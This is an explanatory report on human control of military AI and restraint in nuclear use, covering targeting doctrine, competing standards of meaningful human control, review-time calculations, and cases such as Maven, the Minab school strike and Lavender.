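# Human control of military AI and restraint in its nuclear use

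## How force is authorised and where AI enters the decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets, compare plans and steer weapons. The same techniques are moving towards the warning and communication systems for nuclear weapons. Two principles recur in the debate about how far this should go. Meaningful human control requires that a person have enough information, time, understanding and authority to decide on a use of force and answer for it. Strategic restraint means deliberately not giving AI a military task it could perform, because of the risk to human control or to stability between states. A decision to use force usually follows a series of steps by analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders, and AI can enter at almost any of them.

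### A conventional strike

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, sets minimum standards for every attack. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews notes in its account of the treaty talks. The law also holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, but according to CNN it places no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

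The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the public text of US targeting doctrine, divides targeting into six phases, which may overlap. In the first, the commander of the joint force sets objectives and decides who may approve targets. In the second, analysts study an enemy system, such as an air-defence network, to find the parts on which the rest depends. If they choose a radar site, they open an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information about it, and later add it to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet the site, but only if the commander asks, because vetting every target would overwhelm them. A board or similar body must validate it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). If the site passes, it joins the joint target list, or a restricted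 list if special conditions apply. Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

The third phase involves matching weapons to the target's weak points, which the military calls weaponeering, and estimating the collateral damage. Where civilians may die, the doctrine forbids letting a mechanistic or numeric process settle the decision by itself, a rule that matters a good deal for AI. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. The commander then approves, amends or rejects the prioritised list. Units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the damage and advise whether to strike again.

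When a target appears during operations, the duties of planned targeting are compressed into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target is identified in the second step, and the legal check, damage estimate and approval all happen in the fourth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that commanders may know less about such a target than about a planned one, and that an aircraft with its own sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps with a much shorter approval. The person deciding therefore has the least evidence in the cases where fast software is most attractive.

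A House draft of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI in operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those tasks cover most of the middle of the targeting chain. Software that recognises objects in images can also work at the two ends, finding targets and assessing damage. Much of this is current practice. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US regional command already uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and mission-control platform. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used a range of AI tools to manage their data and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military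 Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That count alone does not show how much AI contributed to choosing the targets, because US commands keep target databases in peacetime and people may have developed many of the targets long before the war.

### Weapons that select and software that advises

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone whose pilot picks each target from a screen is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI, since a sensor and a fixed rule can be enough. A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that gives people assessments, targets or options and leaves the formal decision to them.

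The line between the two is blurred in places. US policy also recognises semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has selected, and the operator may select a "discrete group of potential targets". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how broadly it interprets that phrase. In theory, an operator could select "tanks in this formation" and leave the rest to the drone's computer vision. The definitions, which are in Directive 3000.09, may also change. The Pentagon last reissued the directive in 2023, and on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated version within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

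Officials usually describe these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person selects or approves the target. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. These terms are useful, but they don't indicate how much time or information the person has. A human in the loop may have a day to review a full file, or a few seconds to assess a coloured box on a screen.

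A person can approve every strike and still have little influence on any of them. Suppose a program scans ten thousand buildings and passes forty to an officer, who approves them one by one. The officer never sees the other 9,960. The program also selected the images and scores on the screen, so they are a poor check on it. If superiors expect forty strikes by evening, approval becomes the default and the officer has to justify any refusal. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the danger in the joint US and Israeli operations in Iran as technology driving human decisions when it should enable them. The problem is older than computers, and the best-known case didn't involve one. A commander without software also chooses from what staff present, and a good program might bring up a nearby school that a tired analyst would miss.

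*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, discusses the atomic bombings of 1945. President Truman first learned the details of the bomb in April, from a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, the project's director. It presented the bomb as a way to win the war sooner, and Japan as the target everyone had always expected. In July Groves drafted the strike order, which listed four cities, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Truman took no part in selecting the targets or initiating the order. He could have stopped the bombings, as Knight-Boyle insists, and in his memoirs he claimed the final decision as his own. But others had framed the choice before it reached him, and in practice he could only object.

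### A nuclear launch

Formally, only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

Planning for nuclear use starts years before any crisis. Each US president issues or inherits guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. Military planners turn this guidance into targets and strike options, lawyers review them, and the options go into a book that an aide carries near the president at all times.

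In a crisis, the first step is warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once and send the data to three command centres, in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts detect the missiles later, in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the system uses two independent sources, based on different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. However, Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might decide before the radars have provided any data.

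Next, teams at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at the joint US-Canadian aerospace command assess the attack and report how confident they are that it is real. Increasingly senior officials join a conference call, and the president joins last unless the attack looks massive. When participants begin discussing strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. The president may choose one, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait.

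To order a nuclear launch, the US president reads out a code that proves who is speaking. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, and the launch crews compare it with codes in their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. On a submarine, four people have to take part in the launch. Nobody can recall a missile once it has been launched.

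A president can also start the process by raising nuclear use unprompted. With no incoming missile to force a quick decision, officers would have time to ask why.

Many people take part in a nuclear launch, but most of them check only whether the order is authentic. They guard very well against a launch the president did not order, but do almost nothing to prevent one the president orders by mistake. Preventing a mistaken order depends entirely on the earlier stages of warning, assessment and advice, where AI has most to offer.

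Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists its five functions as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks and procedures used to warn, order and direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service notes that, by some estimates, American NC3 consists of 250 separate systems. A promise that a human will always decide covers only one of the five functions, and leaves open whether AI may be used in those systems.

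Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses an imaginary Russian first strike to show where AI might help. It could combine data from many sensors and distinguish real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms planted by hackers. It could also provide decision aids for the conference or share warnings among allies. Hays thinks clearer warning might give people more time to confer, but also reports that other experts fear such aids would make a miscalculation more likely.

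It is hard to establish how much of this is under way. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into these systems or into the formal decision. Yet six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate of opportunities for adopting AI "into the nuclear systems architecture", with a human in the loop. The two statements are difficult to reconcile unless Shanahan meant "directly" in a narrow sense. He worries more about the indirect routes. An intelligence summary from a language model, or an object that Maven has labelled in a conventional war, may shape what the president hears, perhaps without anyone on the call knowing that AI was involved.

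How much a false or doubtful warning matters depends on when a state means to fire. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. The alternatives are to fire after the first detonations or to ride out the whole attack and answer later. Washington deliberately keeps its preference vague. (Usage varies too: "launch under attack" sometimes means firing after the first detonations and sometimes firing before them.)

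A second-strike force makes waiting possible because its nuclear weapons can survive an attack and be used to retaliate afterwards. The main American example is submarines, which stay hidden and receive orders by radio waves that penetrate seawater. Missiles in silos are at known locations, which gives a president a reason to launch them before they are destroyed. AI could undermine this ability to wait even if it played no part in a launch order. Shanahan argues that if an opponent's AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, a state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and be more tempted to strike first.

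### Two principles and their origins

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from 2013, when the British group Article 36 proposed it and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaigners have sought a treaty ever since. Anews reported that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave government experts two more years to work on an instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Governments have preferred their own wordings, such as the British "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists alongside the American wording.

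Restraint in nuclear use developed differently, through official commissions and summits. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that Washington publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. France, Britain and the United States jointly pledged to maintain human control in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. These pledges are not binding, and they are firmest about the final order, the one step where no government had proposed replacing the human.

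Anyone who has to decide whether AI may take part in a use of force, or to judge whether a person really controls it, will have to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which standard of human control should apply, and what must a person know and be able to do to meet it?
2. How much time does that person actually have?
3. Does an opponent's speed justify going faster?
4. What kind of review lets a person overrule the machine in practice?
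5. Which tests could show that an AI is fit to help warn of a nuclear attack?
6. How do large language models, the AI systems that produce plans and arguments in ordinary language, behave as advisers in a crisis?
7. How good is the case for keeping AI out of nuclear roles altogether?
8. If the exclusion is to be partial, which nuclear tasks may AI perform?
9. Which national rules and contracts would make the limits hold at home?
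10. What can rival states agree on, and how could each check that the other complies?

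## Choosing a standard for human control

Suppose a commander releases a drone that will circle for six hours over 400 square kilometres, out of radio contact, and dive on any air-defence radar that switches on. The commander knows what kind of signal will attract it, but not which radar it will hit, or when. Whether a person controls that attack depends on the standard used, and governments have adopted wordings that lead to different answers.

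### The wordings in use

The American wording would probably allow the drone. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. That judgment can come well before a strike, so a commander who has studied the area, the enemy's radars and the drone's test record has exercised it. The phrase doesn't limit the size of the area or the length of the flight.

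Britain has a second formula besides "appropriate human oversight". Its wider policy, as The Cove quotes it, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which might permit the drone over empty desert and forbid it over a town. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that draws on the work of a NATO research group, explains that human involvement should vary with the use because it serves different purposes, including performance, safety, legality and ethical commitments. This is sensible engineering but a weak limit, because the force that wants to use the weapon also decides what the context requires.

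NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Naming the commander as the responsible officer would mostly meet them. But an officer can be fully responsible for a strike while having had very little influence on it.

"Meaningful human control" originally meant control "over individual attacks". Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) began with two arrangements that hardly any state would defend. In one, a weapon moves around freely and kills without reporting back. In the other, a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. If both are unacceptable, there must be some human control, and it must be substantive. Article 36 (2016) conceded that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" or "sufficient" until states define it. The group still preferred the word because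 it is general and suggests more than an administrative step.

The words "individual attacks" matter more than the adjective because the law of war requires a commander to judge the legality of each attack. The drone's six hours might count as one attack or as several, and if they are several, the machine may not begin each new attack without a fresh human decision. Article 36 fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a series of strikes across a region counts as one. The Cove reports that 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement of September 2025, though Australia, which has worked closely with Washington and London on the issue, was not among them.

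Russia rejects much of this vocabulary. It has argued in submissions to the United Nations that terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate" judgement are not legal concepts and only politicise the discussion. It accepts that humans should keep control of these weapons, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. Russia has a point about the law, since no arms treaty in force defines "meaningful human control". But Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds Russia, already places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Russia's objection is therefore stronger against the word "meaningful" than against the demand for human control. States can avoid the disputed word by spelling out what a person must know and be able to do.

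### What the standard has to specify

The fullest attempts to spell out what human control requires come from Article 36, the researchers Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Together they identify six things for a standard to specify: information, understanding, time, the power to refuse or stop, limits set in advance, and a person who is accountable for the result.

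The person deciding on an attack needs information about its purpose, the harm to avoid, and the place where the weapon will act, including any civilians there. Much of this information comes from other people and from sensors. Article 36 insists that someone must combine it into one informed judgement, and notes that it becomes outdated. A usable standard would specify how old the information may be.

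To understand the system, the user should know which objects will trigger it (including unintended ones), what its warhead does, and how weather or enemy deception can mislead it. The user doesn't need to read its code. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that designers should build for the practical user rather than an ideal one in a laboratory. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is stricter, treating the use of a weapon as tantamount to firing blind if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. Weapons that go on learning after activation are especially worrying because they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

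A time requirement is harder to specify. Roff and Moyes say that "timely" action can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they would accept intervention by another system where people are too slow. That is a large concession, since it lets a machine satisfy a condition of human control. It seems safer to require enough time for the person to make the required check. If there won't be time once the weapon is running, the person has to make the check before activation, and the weapon needs tighter limits.

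A user needs both authority and equipment to refuse or stop an attack. The ICRC wants designs that let the user monitor a weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. Failing that, the weapon needs a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup. The equivalent for software that recommends targets is the freedom to reject a recommendation without harming one's career.

Finally, someone must answer for the result. Investigators will usually start with the officer who activated the weapon or approved the target. Roff and Moyes also want the organisations that produced the system to be accountable. Otherwise, that officer takes the blame for a faulty sensor or a bad map.

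### Control by limits set in advance

Existing artillery shows how limits on area and time can replace supervision. Some shells, such as the German SMArt 155, release munitions that search a small area for the heat of a vehicle's engine and attack the first match. The commander chooses the area but not the vehicle, and Article 36 points out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match. A commander can find out whether a school bus is likely to cross one field in the next few minutes, but nobody can do this for a whole district over a day.

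If the surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer search means less control. But a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a few streets. There is no agreed point at which the area becomes too large, and Article 36 admits that its list of conditions doesn't supply one.

The ICRC derives its limits from a legal argument. Users of an autonomous weapon don't choose the particular target, so they have to judge in advance the legality of every strike it might make, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period in which it operates. They can do this only if the possibilities are few. A warship, a radar or a tank is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one when the weapon finds it. A requisitioned truck is a lawful target only while the enemy is using it, and a family may be fleeing in a similar truck. People's status changes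 even faster, and a sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it.

The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot predict. It would allow the rest to be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with limits on area, duration and number of strikes. The ICRC says most armed forces already use autonomous weapons in roughly this way, with mines as the main exception. The radar-hunting drone meets the rule on targets, but using it over 400 inhabited square kilometres would still be prohibited. Using it over open sea might be allowed if it had a short timer and a reliable way of disabling itself.

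These limits have military drawbacks. They would rule out an autonomous attack on a mobile launcher hidden among houses, even if jamming had made remote control impossible and the launcher was about to fire. Supporters of looser rules can also argue that better sensors will make some of the limits unnecessary. Article 36 anticipated that argument in 2013 and distrusted it, because each claim of greater sophistication could be used to justify searching a wider area for longer.

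### Tracking, tracing and the user's will

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for actions that come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Their account has two conditions. Under "tracking", the whole system, including the machine, its operators and its procedures, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for its effects.

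A practical test for tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. If a school bus with the same engine heat replaced the armoured vehicle, the shell would still strike, because it tracks heat. But when the commander has checked the field and would have held fire if a bus had been near, the commander and the shell together do track the reason for the attack. The officer with the fire button adds nothing to this tracking, because the officer would press it in either case. On this account, therefore, a person in the loop is neither enough for control nor always necessary.

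It is less helpful as a rule for buying or using weapons. The commander's reasons may differ from the designer's or from those recognized in law, and deciding which should prevail takes a further argument. It also sets no threshold for how responsive a system must be. No tester can vary every fact that might matter in a war, and a system that responds to most of them may still miss the one that should stop it from attacking a hospital. Tracing has a similar weakness, since an engineer may understand a weapon thoroughly but know nothing about a particular attack.

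A 2025 paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* also challenges the idea, arguing that a system outside human control while it operates can still carry out its user's will. Ordinary weapons lend this some support, since nobody can call back a shell in flight but people still treat the strike as the gunner's act. The United States argued in a related way in Geneva in 2018 that the important thing is for machines to carry out commanders' intentions.

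This argument holds only as long as the will behind the attack and the facts stay the same. A shell is in the air for about a minute, but in six hours a ceasefire may begin or a convoy of refugees may stop beside the radar. A mine is the extreme case, because it may kill a farmer twenty years after it served the purpose of the soldiers who laid it. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and it stresses that the duty to do everything feasible to cancel a bad attack continues after launch. The argument therefore supports control through narrow limits set in advance, but it doesn't justify releasing a weapon for as long as its fuel lasts. It also doesn't help when an officer is misinformed, since a bomb that hits a false target the officer approved has still carried out the order.

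Military researchers also recognise control exercised beforehand. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a research report released in January 2026, distinguishes real-time from prior control, control by one person from control spread among several, and direct from indirect control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* is stricter, holding that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control in use. The two positions are compatible if "use" includes activation. A commander who sets the area and timer for a particular attack, knowing who is there at the time, is controlling the system's use, but an engineer who chose a default setting five years earlier is not.

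### Software that only recommends

Most of these texts are about weapons that select their own targets, and the ICRC's paper expressly excludes decision-support systems. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that the standard has to cover these systems too. One reason for keeping a person in the process is to catch the machine's mistakes, which requires enough time and information whether the machine fires the weapon or only identifies the target.

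They propose a parallel condition. The people deciding must be able to check whether the software's reports are true, form a considered view of its recommendation, judge the probable effects of acting on it, and filter out what they don't accept. To make this possible, they ask for displays that slow down the gravest decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure.

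It is difficult to decide which decision-support tools the standard should cover. A spreadsheet of fuel stocks supports military decisions, and so does a human analyst, who can also be wrong. Nobody demands meaningful human control over analysts, but a commander can question an analyst, who has a reputation to lose and can produce only so many targets in a day. A workable standard might exclude the fuel spreadsheet but cover any software that proposes or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, because that software's output bears directly on the duties of distinction and proportionality.

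An explicit standard would make an armed force demonstrate that its officers had the time and the evidence to verify the target. The officer's existing duty to verify doesn't show that anyone was able to do so. The extension would therefore add something even if, as Amoroso and colleagues think, existing law can be read as requiring this kind of control.

The NATO research group takes a similar position. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group treats control as part of a wider system of people, machines and organisations, which needs attention throughout the life of the technology. On that view, it makes little difference whether the software or an officer releases the weapon. The group's report offers 17 approaches to securing control, from technical design to training. They may help a designer a good deal, but a commander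 also needs to know when to refuse a system, and the six conditions are more useful for that.

### The same conditions applied to two systems

A ship's close-in weapon system is a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects an approaching object, classifies it as a threat and fires, usually while an operator watches. The best-known system for recommending targets is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. This report's account of it comes from unnamed officers who spoke to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call.

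| Condition | Ship's missile defence, properly used | Target recommendations, as the officers described them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The captain knows the threat and the nearby traffic before activation | The reviewer has no time to study the evidence on each target |
| Understanding | Speed and direction define a threat, and the crew can learn what else might trigger the gun | The reviewer may not be able to tell why the software marked a person |
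| Time | Seconds for each missile, but much longer to decide on activation | About 20 seconds for each target |
| Power to refuse or stop | The operator can hold fire or switch the system off | The reviewer may refuse, but superiors reward approvals |
| Advance limits | Incoming objects, at short range, for the period of danger | People, in a densely populated territory |
| Person who answers | The captain who ordered automatic mode | The reviewer signs for a judgement largely made elsewhere |

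The ship can meet the standard even though nobody approves the individual shots. A missile may leave the crew less than a minute to respond, so the captain instead decides whether to switch on automatic mode in a given place and time, and can make that decision with care. The ICRC notes that the law may require a slower weapon if one would allow a person to intervene and spare civilians. Against a missile about to hit the ship, a slower weapon would usually not work.

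The same gun fails the conditions if the captain leaves it on automatic in a strait full of civilian aircraft. It can also endanger friendly ships. In 1991 the automatic gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at decoy material released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*. The *Jarrett*'s crew lacked information about the surroundings because they had not allowed for what the *Missouri* might put into the air.

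The second system fails even though a person approves every target. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between a shortage of time caused by the situation and one created by superiors. The reviewers faced no approaching missile, but the officers said that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that their superiors judged them by the number they produced. One officer used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was male. The software reportedly erred in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes by marking men with little or no connection to an armed group, a mistake that checking the target's sex cannot detect.

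The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Cove, it says that the figures are baseless, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that such systems are meant to aid human analysis, not replace it. If officers did examine independent evidence on each person, with time to weigh it and no quota to meet, the software could satisfy more of the conditions. It would still help select people in crowded places, so the review would have to be thorough enough to make up for the missing limits.

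A rejection rate well below the known error rate is a danger sign, and an inspector can look for it without settling the dispute. If ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only one, they have approved at least nine wrong targets.

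## Working out how much time a person has to decide

An inspector can estimate how long reviewers have without opening a single target file. Multiply the number of reviewers by the time each of them works, and divide by the number of decisions they have to make:

review time per decision = reviewers × working time ÷ decisions

A reviewer here may be one officer or a team that judges each target together. The time for examining the evidence is the result minus the minutes each decision takes in waiting for data and consulting other people, unless the reviewer can work on another file in the meantime. If the required check takes longer than that, nobody is really doing it, however good the written procedure is.

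### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, an average of one every 86.4 seconds. A single commander approving them one at a time, without sleeping, would have had that long for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had 14.4 minutes per target. If they spent four of those minutes waiting for imagery and three on the phone to a lawyer, they would have had 7.4 minutes left.

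Even that assumes ten teams on duty around the clock, which takes twenty teams on 12-hour shifts. With only ten teams working 12 hours each, the time for each file falls to 7.2 minutes, and the same waiting and phoning would leave 12 seconds. An officer who has to sign every file still has only 86.4 seconds for each one, however many teams prepare them. The available time therefore has to be calculated separately for each role.

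This calculation assumes that people reviewed the targets on the day of the strikes. Yet in the U.S. Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described "hundreds of preplanned targets" and months, in some cases years, of planning. If the ten teams had worked eight hours a day during the 30 days in which US forces were gathering in the region, they would have had 144 minutes for each of the thousand targets, ten times as long as on the day of the strikes. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the first day's targets, how many targets they had approved beforehand, or when anyone last checked them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, called the time for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but he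 gave no figure.

Preparation helps less with targets that appear during the fighting. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), or one every three to five minutes. Free Press Journal reported that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 8 April, and that over 4,000 of these had emerged in real time. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the same total over 38 days, so those 4,000 averaged one every 13.7 minutes. But such targets come in bursts. If twenty appear in an hour, a single approving officer has three minutes for each, so an inspector should ask about the busiest hour as well as the average.

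### What Maven did, and with how many people

Before Maven, analysts moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. The software put those systems on one screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* By 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision programs draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone images. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result.

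Large language models came later. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the programme, says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that these models speed up the work around the targets but don't find them. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. It is uncertain how far commanders in the Iran war depended on any of this. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called the extent unclear in March, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss the system's performance.

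Maven is often said to have cut a targeting staff from 2,000 people to 20. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), the source of this figure, describes exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. The figure is good evidence that software can replace a lot of labour, but it is not evidence that 20 people reviewed the targets in Iran, or that the 20 in the exercise would have noticed a school.

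Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, because so much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the programme's first director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The argument is clearly right in part, but a claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, suggests that the time spent on analysis has fallen too. Rudaw reported him as saying that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. At 40 hours a week, even the smaller team of 2003 spent about 52 hours on each target, including about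 an hour and a half of analysis if Cukor's 3 per cent is right. The one person in 2026 had under five minutes per target, or under ten by working double hours. Both men were speaking loosely, and Sankar was promoting his company's product, so the figures are rough. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten for the time spent on analysis to have stayed the same.

### The school in Minab

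On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

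The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show a barrier between the two by about 2016, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school had its own website. The official American targeting database still listed the building as part of the base.

US officials had several chances to correct the record. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years without updating the entry. Citing CNN, Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that as war approached, analysts updated the records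 of mobile and more threatening sites first and left those of fixed sites largely unverified. The targeting system flagged some records as out of date. Senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times about two more causes. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Cuts had also reduced the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The investigators linked all of this to the order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list.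 Maven had helped cut the time needed to prepare such lists from hours to several minutes.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed humans and the stale data they had supplied. Both accounts are compatible with the investigators' complaint of over-reliance, since software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something else.

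Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them, so the account of the causes comes largely from unnamed officials. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

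More time would have prevented only some of these failures. Acting on the warnings about old records mainly required time, because somebody had to recheck each site. Recent enough images already existed, and comparing one with the file might have taken half an hour. Even if all thousand records had needed this check, it would have taken 500 hours, or about two days for twenty analysts on 12-hour shifts. Commanders could also have left doubtful sites off the first day's list, because a building, unlike a missile launcher, would still be there the next day.

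More time alone would not have brought up the analyst's 2019 remark. An officer with a whole day but only the official database would still have found the site listed as a naval facility. To get fresher data, the officer needed a connection between two systems that the government already owned. The civilian-harm review was missing because of a shortage of people, whom the formula counts as reviewers. It is uncertain whether that team would have caught the error, but its job was to map the civilians around a target.

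### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The Israeli officers who described Lavender reported an extreme shortage of time. *Black Box Warfare*, a study quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says the system identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or three years for one person and less than eight weeks for twenty. So if the reviews really were that short, a lack of staff does little to justify it in a large army.

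Later reporting casts doubt on the 20-second figure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the early accounts of operators having only seconds "likely incorrect", citing 2024 work by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence in an identification that Israeli commanders had decided was enough. They mention this only in a footnote, and it contradicts officers who described their own work, so the question remains open.

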